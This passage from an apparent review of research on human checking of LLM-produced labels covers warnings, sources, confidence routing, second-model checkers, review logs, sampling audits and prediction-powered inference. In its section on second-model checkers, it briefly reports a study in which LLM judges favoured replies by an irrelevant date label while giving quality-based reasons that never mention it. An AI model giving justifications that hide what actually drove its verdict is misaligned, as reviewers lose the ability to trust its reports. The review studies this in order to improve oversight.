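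The positive result has weaknesses. The study had no group without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after a pilot with paid online workers produced mostly unusable responses. The lesson also made predictions worse in four subjects. For questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people matched questions to descriptions that did not apply. An analyst who has learned that a model struggles with "indirect complaints" could similarly start seeing them where there are none.

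Better models leave fewer error patterns to teach people. Stringham and colleagues looked for school maths skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Even a person who learned that one pattern perfectly would have no guidance on the rest of GPT-4o's errors. The patterns can also be hard to find. The researchers scored automatically generated descriptions out of 5 for how well they matched known patterns. The method from the 2023 study scored at most 3.25, while simply asking GPT-4o to describe the errors scored close to 4 in the better cases.

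AI-literacy training is broader and covers how LLMs work and why they make mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson on these topics did not reduce overreliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a later intervention improved how students regulated their use of an LLM in a science task, but this is not the same as catching its errors. The physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course were still misled by planted errors in ChatGPT-4o's advice. A reviewer who knows only that models can be wrong still can't tell which labels on the screen are wrong, and a list of failure patterns is at least meant to help with that.

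### Splitting a long text into claims

Long texts are hard to check because the reader has to keep many details in mind. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that splits two chatbot replies into short claims and shows them side by side. Lines connect similar claims, and claims that seem less relevant to the user's question appear in lighter grey. The full replies stay available.

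In the main experiment, 160 people chose the more helpful of two replies, five times with this interface and five times with plain text. Shi and colleagues counted a choice as accurate if it matched the preference recorded in a public dataset. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and the gain was 6.4 points among participants who were not fully certain of their answers. Each choice took 18 seconds longer on average. At this rate, a project would get one more matching choice for about every 21 comparisons, and those comparisons would take more than six extra minutes in total.

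A smaller test with 36 people compared the full interface with versions that lacked some of its parts. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without the connecting lines and about 63% without the grey shading. With only three comparisons per person in each version, these differences are too small to show which part matters.

The participants in *DxHF* chose between two replies and never saw a suggested answer, so the experiment does not show whether claims help people reject a wrong label. They could still help, because a label such as "refund complaint" is easier to check against one sentence about a refund than against a page of an interview. People in the *Evalet* study also listed more problems when the LLM rated separate fragments of a text.

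Splitting a text into claims also creates risks. The software selects which claims to fade, so it can hide the sentence that matters. One participant warned that people might analyse the pieces without forming an overall impression of the text. Shi and colleagues accept that the interface is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. For example, splitting a sarcastic comment into literal claims could remove the only evidence of sarcasm.

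### Error rates, confidence and forced pauses

The simplest way to show uncertainty is to tell users how often the model is wrong overall. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this by asking people to classify images of fictional tissue as having more dark or more light cells. The AI recommendation above each image was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the other 10, which all had the same 40/60 mix of colours.

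In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The first group misclassified 13% of the misleading images, the second 20%, and the third 29%. The notice about errors helped significantly only in the second half of the AI-assisted images, and only compared with no notice. It did not make people reject noticeably more correct recommendations.

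People who read no notice followed the most wrong advice, even though they apparently learned the error rate without one. When asked afterwards, they estimated the rate at 22.3% on average, closer to the true 16.7% than either of the other groups. The notice may have worked by prompting people to look at each image before accepting the label.

A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes had a similar effect in a second experiment with 198 people, where the error rate on the misleading images was about 17% with the warning and 30% without it. In a third experiment with 243 people, the same warning barely helped (32% with it and 35% without). People who worked without any AI were wrong on only 4% of those images, so removing the wrong advice would have helped far more than the warning did. The weak result in the third experiment resembles Akter's, in which school-plan analysts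 moved towards the LLM's labels almost as much with a warning as without one.

These experiments also raise a problem for blind labels. In the second experiment, the researchers switched the AI off after 60 images and had people continue alone. People who had not been warned still misclassified about 28% of the kind of image the AI used to get wrong, while those who had been warned misclassified about 14%. An analyst who has spent weeks reviewing a model's labels may therefore repeat its mistakes in labels that are supposed to be independent.

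A more precise display would show a confidence level for each label. This helps reviewers if labels marked "90% sure" are right about 90% of the time, but it can make checking worse if the model gives high confidence to many wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the tool marks 20 of these as doubtful and 30 as certain. A reviewer who would catch 70% of errors without the display finds 35. If the display raises that rate to 80% for the doubtful labels and lowers it to 40% for the certain ones, the reviewer finds only 28.

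*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that poor calibration limits how useful displays of uncertainty are. According to Kim and colleagues' review, only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on LLMs appropriately. Forced pauses also have a mixed record. They are a type of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Liu and colleagues write that these designs add mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice.

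An experiment by Liu and colleagues helps explain why a pause might fail, though it did not test a pause or a confidence display. They had 77 people do a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with an LLM whose answers contained planted errors, and recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing. People who avoided the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who let errors through often skipped the instructions and copied whole sections. Some of them hesitated and asked the LLM follow-up questions but accepted the wrong information anyway, so more time to doubt the answer might not have helped them.

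This fits Beck's experiment on emissions figures, in which time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. Liu and colleagues propose interrupting people only when their behaviour suggests they are not checking, such as when they paste a long answer without reading it. That would spare careful users the delay. However, the link between behaviour and errors is a correlation, so making someone scroll more slowly might not improve their checking.

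### A second model as checker

Another option is to have a second LLM check the first one's labels and send only the disagreements to a person. This saves human time, but it catches errors only if the second model judges independently. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing an earlier score affects the checker.

Eight LLMs scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, using three versions of the prompt. The first version contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The second also described the text as a revision. The third added the number of the attempt and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from the scores below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text. They ran each combination of model, text and prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures,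 for 192,000 attempted evaluations.

The added details lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. Even a small drop can make a text near the pass mark fail. For the same texts, the pass rate fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

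The later scores moved towards the earlier ones, but the size of the earlier score seemed to matter less than whether there was one. In a closer analysis of a few models and tasks, a very low score had about the same effect as one just below the pass mark. The models may have been reacting to the fact that the text had failed before. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment does not show whether a high score would make a checker more lenient.

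A low earlier score is normally a reason to expect a weak text, and nobody told the models that the score was random. Collins's defence of people who follow AI advice could therefore apply to the models too. But when a checker influenced by the first score agrees with it, that agreement adds little new evidence.

The effect also appeared with labels. On classification data from industry that people had already labelled, the added details prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10.18% of correct judgements to the wrong label the researchers had assigned. Asking the models to reason step by step or to disregard the added details did not reduce the effect on scores, although the second instruction improved accuracy somewhat in the classification test. Leaving the earlier judgement out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable than either instruction.

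A checker that can't see the first label may still make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels wrong.

| How the two models' errors overlap | Labels they disagree on | First model's errors among them | First model's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance only | 180 | 90 | 10 |
| Half are the same | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In both rows, half of the disagreements are real errors by the first model, so a reviewer who looks only at disagreements would not notice that the second arrangement misses five times as many errors. The models' errors can overlap heavily, as with Schroeder's quotes, where Llama's labels matched GPT-4's much better than they matched those of blind readers. Measuring this overlap requires checking some of the labels on which the models agree.

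Asking the second model for its reasons may not help either. In *The Silent Judge*, researchers labelled replies with irrelevant details, such as whether they came from 1950 or 2025, and had LLM judges compare them. The judges favoured the replies labelled as new, but they justified their choices by the quality of the content and almost never mentioned the dates. A reviewer could similarly get a sensible comment about the text from the second model, with no sign that an earlier score had influenced its verdict.

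### Which changes improved detection

Design changes worked better when they gave people something to check. The table shows the effects on wrong and right answers separately where the experiments allow it.

| Change | Wrong answers | Right answers | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Better first answers, no significant gain in final ones | Final answers not reported | A full judgement for every item |
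| Explanations | Accepted 5 points more often | Accepted 11 points more often | 2 to 10 seconds |
| Sources | Accepted 10 points less often | Accepted 6 points more often | 11 to 30 seconds |
| Contradictory explanations | Accepted 14 points less often than consistent ones | Not tested | No significant difference |
| Notice or warning about AI errors | Followed 3 to 16 points less often | No significant change in the first experiment | A sentence to read |

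Of these changes, only sources clearly helped with both kinds of answer. Splitting text into claims also raised accuracy slightly, but on a different task. Lessons about failure patterns helped people predict errors but didn't improve their final answers, so there is little reason to expect more accurate labels from them. The short AI-literacy lesson and the warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment made little or no difference.

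Removing explanations is the clearest example of a change that only makes people more suspicious. Kim's participants rejected about 5 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also 11 more of every 100 right ones, when they saw the bare answer instead of an answer with an explanation and no sources. Removing explanations to reduce overreliance would therefore make the results worse unless more than about 70% of the answers were wrong.

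Warnings are harder to classify. Vicente and Matute found no significant loss on right recommendations in their first experiment, but they could have missed a small loss that still matters. On images with the opposite 60/40 mix, which were about as difficult and had right recommendations, people who read a notice that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made errors 7% of the time, compared with 5% for people who read no notice. If that 2-point difference were real, the notice would still help with the AI in the experiment, which was wrong on one image in six. But with a model that gets 50 of 1,000 labels wrong, the notice would lead reviewers to reject 8 more wrong labels and 19 more right ones.

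## Speed against control: review records, routing and sampling

Sources, warnings and other design changes can help only with items a person opens. An analyst with 10,000 labelled comments could open all of them, only the ones most likely to be wrong, or a random sample. The table compares these options at 19 seconds per comment, the median time in a UK government review described below.

| What the analyst reads | Time | What the analyst can correct | What remains |
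|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 comments | 53 hours | Any label | Errors missed while reading |
| The 1,000 with the lowest model confidence | 5 hours | Labels in that group | Errors the model made confidently |
| A random 400 | 2 hours | Labels in the sample, and estimates for the whole set | Nearly all the individual errors |

Reading everything gives the analyst the most control, but when the model is rarely wrong, the analyst can introduce more errors than they fix. Routing and sampling save time by leaving most labels as they are.

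### Waiting for a re-score

Control also depends on how soon users can see what a correction did. Attune's formula requires 62,625 comparisons for 500 records before the user sees any scores. The LLM also fills in the table of criteria, with one call for each record and criterion, so 20 criteria would add 10,000 calls. If each comparison took one second and the tool ran 50 at a time, the comparisons alone would take about 21 minutes.

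Later re-scores take much less computation because Attune reuses the comparisons. When a teacher drags an essay to a new score, the tool solves the integer program again without new LLM comparisons. A tool that rewrites its prompt and re-scores all 500 records makes 500 calls per correction, so it would match Attune's initial number of calls after about 125 corrections. The eight experts who tried Attune each made one to three chat requests, plus some direct edits. Attune therefore probably makes more calls in total, but most of the waiting comes before the user starts testing corrections.

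This approach becomes impractical for large collections because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of records. For 5,000 records, the formula gives about 6.25 million comparisons. Chopra and colleagues suggest that future work could choose the comparisons adaptively to reduce their number.

After a re-score, Attune can show which scores changed, so the user can read those records first. This helps the user find unwanted changes quickly, but not records that should have changed and didn't.

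### Six-tenths of a second per frame

Work records show how fast people review on real projects. In *OpenVeil*, Yang and Hostens (2026) describe software that hides people in videos so that researchers can publish the footage. They used it on 1,173 videos of calves from two dairy farms, 50.8 million frames in all. One model proposes boxes around anything that might be a person, and another discards the boxes that don't seem to contain one. A person then checks some of the frames, including those with the largest hidden areas, those with boxes the second model only just rejected, and a random sample. Looking at every frame for 0.6 seconds would have taken more than 8,000 hours.

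One of the two researchers made decisions on 3,194 frames in about 2.4 hours. The median was 0.6 seconds per frame, but the average was about 2.7 seconds because a few frames took much longer. The interface makes this pace possible because pressing Enter accepts a frame and opens the next one, a single key deletes a box, and one click adds a candidate box that the software had not used.

The reviewer removed 1,763 of the 6,362 proposed boxes (28%), mostly because they contained calves or objects or were loosely drawn around a group. This suggests that the reviewer was looking at the frames, despite the median of 0.6 seconds. People can often tell at a glance whether a box contains a calf or a person, and the question is the same for every frame.

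A label on a long text takes longer to check than a label on a video frame. The reviewer has to read the text, remember how the codebook defines the label and consider whether another label would fit better. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading a 140-word comment once takes 35 seconds. A median of 0.6 seconds, enough time to read two or three words, would therefore be strong evidence of carelessness for long comments, but it is weak evidence for video frames.

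The log doesn't show that the reviewer caught every error, either. The reviewer added only 18 boxes in all 3,194 frames. The software may have missed very few people, or the reviewer may have overlooked the same half-hidden people it did. In a test set of 731 frames, the software covered all 172 people that the reviewer had marked, but 168 of the reviewer's boxes had started as the software's suggestions. Yang and Hostens acknowledge that a person missed by both would not appear in any of their counts. Removing some correct boxes in advance and counting how many the reviewer restored would have helped to measure how often the reviewer overlooked people the software missed.

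The log is also incomplete. The reviewer checked 3,004 frames for training the second model, but the tool recorded a decision for only 622 because it logs a frame only when someone saves it. The other 2,382 needed no change. Anyone using such a log to judge how carefully reviewers work would have no timings for most of the labels the reviewers accepted.

### What reviewers changed in public consultations

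The UK government has published similar records for text. Its Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool that uses LLMs to sort responses to public consultations into themes. A reviewer sees one response with Consult's themes already ticked, changes any that seem wrong and saves the result. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) covers a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. A separate *Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025) covers far more responses, from a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits.

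| | Scottish Government | DWP |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 6 | 125 |
| Responses left unchanged | 60% | 73% |
| Themes added | 1,671 | 19,047 |
| Themes removed | 763 | 6,498 |
| Median time per response | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Average length of responses reviewed in under 5 seconds | 12 words | 14 words |
| Average length of those that took over a minute | 138 words | 70 words |

Most of the very fast decisions were plausible, since people can read 12 to 14 words in about three seconds. Even among responses they finished in under five seconds, the DWP reviewers changed an average of 0.4 themes per response, so they weren't just saving every response unchanged. Both evaluations conclude that reviewers took the time that longer and more complex answers needed. But long answers also take longer to skim, and ticking boxes takes time, so the timings can't show whether someone who changed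 nothing had read the whole response.

The share of unchanged responses is also hard to interpret. In the DWP evaluation, a single reviewer left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers chose identical themes for 65%. The Incubator for AI takes this as evidence that Consult is at least as good as a human process. However, all of these reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own.

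Starting from the same labels can by itself make two reviewers agree with the tool more than with each other. Suppose both begin with the same ticked boxes and each independently changes 27% of the responses. On about 53% of responses (0.73 × 0.73), neither makes a change. Unless they make identical changes elsewhere, they agree with each other only on those responses, although each agrees with the tool on 73%. This would happen even if the tool had made many more errors that neither of them noticed. The two DWP figures also come from different phases of the review, and policy staff gave feedback on the themes between those phases.

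Blind labels would provide a better comparison, because Schroeder's experiment showed that people agree with a model much less when they can't see its answers. The UK Department for Transport tested its Consultation Analysis Tool both ways, first against blind human analysis and then in a live pilot where reviewers could see and amend the tool's output. The difference between the two results would indicate how much of the agreement depends on seeing the output first.

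The Scottish reviewers hardly changed the ranking of themes, which Makinson and colleagues argue is what matters for policy. On one question, though, their corrections changed which theme came first, so a minister who asked for the most common view would have received a different answer. Consult had assigned theme A to 318 responses and theme B to 277, while the reviewers ended with 250 for A and 329 for B. No theme on that question moved more than one place.

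Theme A accounted for more than half of the theme labels that reviewers removed on that question, so checking a few dozen responses labelled A would probably have revealed the problem. Reviewers also added "Other" to 14% of responses, sometimes because they had found a new theme and sometimes because they had overlooked an existing one. A random sample of 100 responses would include about 14 of these, enough to prompt someone to check the list for missing themes.

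The Scottish reviewers hoped to check only a share of responses in future, but they wanted more confidence in Consult first. A later project may already have done this. Horton (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking its output. If 22 hours was the total staff time, that is under 1.6 seconds per response. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds, the experts would have had time for only about 3,400 responses, so they must have read only a fraction of the total or worked much faster than the Scottish reviewers.

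### Sending the uncertain items to people

People can make better use of limited time by choosing which responses to read. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok does this when labelling videos that may break its rules. A model estimates the probability that each video is a violation. The system accepts the label "violation" if the probability is above an upper threshold and "no violation" if it is below a lower one. People label the videos in between. If the first person's label differs from the model's, a second person casts the deciding vote.

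The team tried many pairs of thresholds and looked for the one that let the model label the most videos without lowering overall quality below that of human labelling alone. For sexually suggestive content, the target was an F1 of at least 0.730. The tests suggested that the model could do up to 38.2% of this labelling, and the reported saving after deployment was 27%. Savings were 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. A person took 35 to 80 seconds to label a video, and the platform labels about 200,000 videos a day, so even a 27% saving is large.

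TikTok keeps some control over the labels that aren't routed to a person. Quality staff check a sample of them, at the same rate as they check human labels, and corrections made on appeal go back into the training data. TikTok uses the labels to train other models and to estimate how common each problem is, not to remove videos directly.

A good overall score can still hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Chen and colleagues tested their most advanced labeller on sexually suggestive content in different languages. Its F1 ranged from 72.4% to 79.1% across the five largest language groups. In the weakest group, it wrongly flagged 13.2% of acceptable videos, compared with 8.6% in the other groups. The system could therefore meet its overall target while treating creators in one language worse. A random quality check might take a long time to reveal this if it sampled few videos in that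 language.

The TikTok team also considered replacing the human voters with more models. They decided against it because a second or third model often gave the same label as the first, so a majority vote would add little.

### Mistakes made with confidence

Routing by confidence misses any error the model makes with high confidence. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026) found that how a classifier is trained can make such errors more common. They trained small language models to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, some on 3,800 human labels and others on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They tested all the models against the majority labels of human annotators.

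The table shows how many of the classifiers' errors had a confidence above 0.90. The last column assumes that people review everything at or below 0.90 and catch 70% of the errors they see. The ranges cover four base models.

| Source of training labels | Errors with confidence above 0.90 | Errors caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2–14% | 60–69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11–30% | 49–62 |
| Qwen3.5 | 21–39% | 43–55 |

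The classifiers that learned from GPT-5.2 were more accurate overall on three of the four base models, so they could still leave fewer errors in total. But a reviewer who relied on the threshold would see a smaller share of their errors.

One comment reads, in translation, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by *Leitkultur*, a term for a national culture that immigrants are expected to adopt. An emoji signals sarcasm, but the comment could be mocking either tolerance or the demand to assimilate. All three kinds of classifier chose the label that the human majority had rejected. If comments with confidence below 0.90 were sent for review, only the classifier that had learned from people would have sent this one, with a confidence of 0.88. The other two had confidences of 0.94 and 0.92.

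Hakimi and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to LLM supervision, but the classifiers trained on LLM labels also had more than six times as many examples. More training data can make a classifier more confident regardless of where the labels came from, so it may explain part of the difference.

The damage also depends on how the tool chooses items for review. If a classifier becomes more confident about everything, a rule that sends people the items below 0.90 confidence will send fewer of them. A rule that sends the least confident 20% will send the same items as before, as long as their order hasn't changed. Routing by rank therefore protects against a general rise in confidence, but not against a model that assigns higher confidence to its mistakes than to its correct answers.

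### Reading in order of suspicion

A tool can also use an LLM's verdict to decide what people should read first. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) tested this on two datasets of English sentences paired with translations into formal logic. Experts checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and found that about 42% of the translations in each sample were wrong.

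An LLM then judged each translation as right, wrong or uncertain, and wrote a new one unless it judged the translation right. The proposed reading order was malformed outputs first, then uncertain cases and those judged wrong, then those judged right. The researchers simulated a perfect reviewer who followed this order and fixed every error. With the best of the three models they tried, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had read about 20% of the entries, and MALLS after 5%. When reading the original entries in random order, the reviewer had to read 76% of either dataset to reach the same accuracy.

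Part of this gain comes from the LLM's rewrites rather than a better reading order. FOLIO started with 57.5% of its translations right, so a reviewer working alone would have to read and fix at least 32.5% of the entries to reach 90%, even with a perfect order. The simulated reviewer needed to read only 20%, so the LLM's rewrites must have raised accuracy by at least 12.5 percentage points. For MALLS, they must have raised it by at least 27 points.

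The user therefore gives up control over more than the reading order, because the LLM also changes entries that no person may ever read. It can also make correct entries wrong. When the researchers ran the same process on 213 student translations that instructors had already verified, accuracy fell by up to 5%. A tool could keep the reading order but leave each rewrite as a suggestion until someone accepts it, though review would then take longer.

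A real reviewer would also do worse than the simulated one. Someone who fixed 70% of FOLIO's errors and never broke a correct entry would reach only about 87% accuracy after reading the whole dataset. The LLM judged about half of the entries "right", and more than 97% of those were correct, so its verdicts were useful for deciding what to leave until last. Brunello and colleagues recommend testing the LLM judge on a small set before using this method with a new dataset or model.

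### What a random sample can show

Routing and ordering both direct reviewers to suspicious items, so the errors found there don't show how many remain elsewhere. A random sample can provide that estimate because every item has the same chance of being selected. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 100 random items, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2.95%, using the same formula applied earlier to the few items the Attune experts checked.

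A reviewer who misses some errors could find none even if the error rate were higher. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the upper limit on that rate rises from 2.95% to about 4.2% (2.95/0.7). If the errors are misapplied definitions, which Beck's participants caught only 31% of the time, it rises to about 9.5% (2.95/0.31).

*LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) describes a tool with this kind of audit built in. The tool asks an LLM to list what fictional characters do and to infer personality traits from their behaviour. The user then rates randomly chosen entries, shown next to the original text. In an example using the script of *The Simpsons Movie*, 100 entries were reviewed, of which 95% were rated correct, 4% questionable and 1% incorrect. The intervals were 89% to 98% for correct entries and 0% to 5% for incorrect ones, so the audit rules out a very poor result but cannot distinguish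 a nearly perfect one from one with several errors per hundred entries.

The reviewer had doubts about 5 of the 100 entries. If the reviewer never doubted a correct entry but caught only 70% of the errors, the best estimate of the true error rate would be about 7%. A reviewer who also doubted 5% of correct entries would flag about 5 in 100 even if the LLM had made no mistakes. In general, if a reviewer flags a share *q* of the sample, the estimated error rate is

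*e* = (*q* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

where *H* and *F* are again the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates. Using this formula requires a separate test of the reviewer, for example with planted errors.

Rosenbusch points out that the audit doesn't score omissions. In another example, an LLM annotated *Pride and Prejudice* twice, producing 578 annotations when it worked a chapter at a time and 1,981 when it worked in sections of about two pages. Rosenbusch checked 50 annotations from each set and found similar accuracy. An audit of the first set alone would not have shown that splitting the book differently could produce about 1,400 more. To look for omissions, the auditor has to sample pages of the book and read them for behaviour the LLM didn't list.

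The number of independent cases also matters. All 172 people in the OpenVeil test set were covered, which gives an upper limit of about 1.7% for the share of people missed. But these people appeared in only 52 frames, and people in the same frame share its lighting and camera angle. Counting frames instead gives a limit of about 5.6%. Comments can also be related, such as when one customer writes ten of them or when hundreds of people send the same campaign letter.

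A sample large enough to check the collection as a whole can still be too small to check a rare label. If 2% of comments are about safety, a random sample of 100 will contain about two safety comments. An analyst who cares most about that label needs a separate sample of comments the model labelled as safety, and another of comments it labelled as something else.

### Correcting a total

Analysts often need an overall figure, such as the share of comments that complain about refunds, more than they need each label. "Prediction-Powered Inference" (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that estimates such figures by combining a model's labels for a whole collection with human labels for a random sample. The method uses the sample to measure the model's average error, then subtracts that error from the model's estimate.

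Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 texts as positive. People then label a random 400 of them without seeing the model's answers and find that 25% are positive, while the model labelled 31% of the same 400 as positive. In the sample, the model's figure is 6 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is

30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%

The estimate is slightly lower than the 25% that people found because the sample happened to contain a few too many texts that the model marks positive. The estimate adjusts for this using the model's labels for the other texts.

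They can also make the estimate more precise. Suppose the model wrongly marked 32 of the 400 texts as positive and missed 8 positive ones. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 3 points either side of 24%, compared with about 4 points using the human labels alone. People would have to label more than 700 texts to get the same precision without the model. The benefit shrinks as the model gets worse, and in this example, the human labels alone would be about as precise if the model and the people disagreed on nearly a fifth of the texts.

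The method requires a random sample and human labels accurate enough to treat as the truth, but it doesn't assume that the model is accurate or that its confidence is meaningful. Labels from routing can't replace the random sample, because they come from texts on which the model was unsure and probably made more mistakes than usual. Where several labels are defensible, the corrected total reflects the interpretation of whoever labelled the sample.

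Showing reviewers the model's labels would make the corrected estimate less accurate but seemingly more precise. Suppose reviewers see the labels for the same 400 texts and leave two-thirds of the model's mistakes in place. They would mark 29% of the sample as positive instead of 25%. The measured error would shrink from 6 points to 2, and the estimate for the whole collection would be 28%. The interval would narrow to about 2 points either way, because the reviewers and the model would appear to agree on almost everything, and the true figure of 24% would fall outside it.

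Even a good correction to the total doesn't change the individual labels. The model has still marked 3,000 of the 10,000 texts as positive, although the corrected total is 2,400. If its errors in the whole collection match those in the sample, about 800 of the 3,000 are wrong and another 200 positive texts are missing. The analyst can report 24% with reasonable confidence, but someone who uses the list to reply to customers will write to about 800 people by mistake. The correction may also not hold for smaller groups. If only 20 of the 400 sampled texts came from Scotland, they would be too few to estimate the error in the model's Scottish total reliably.
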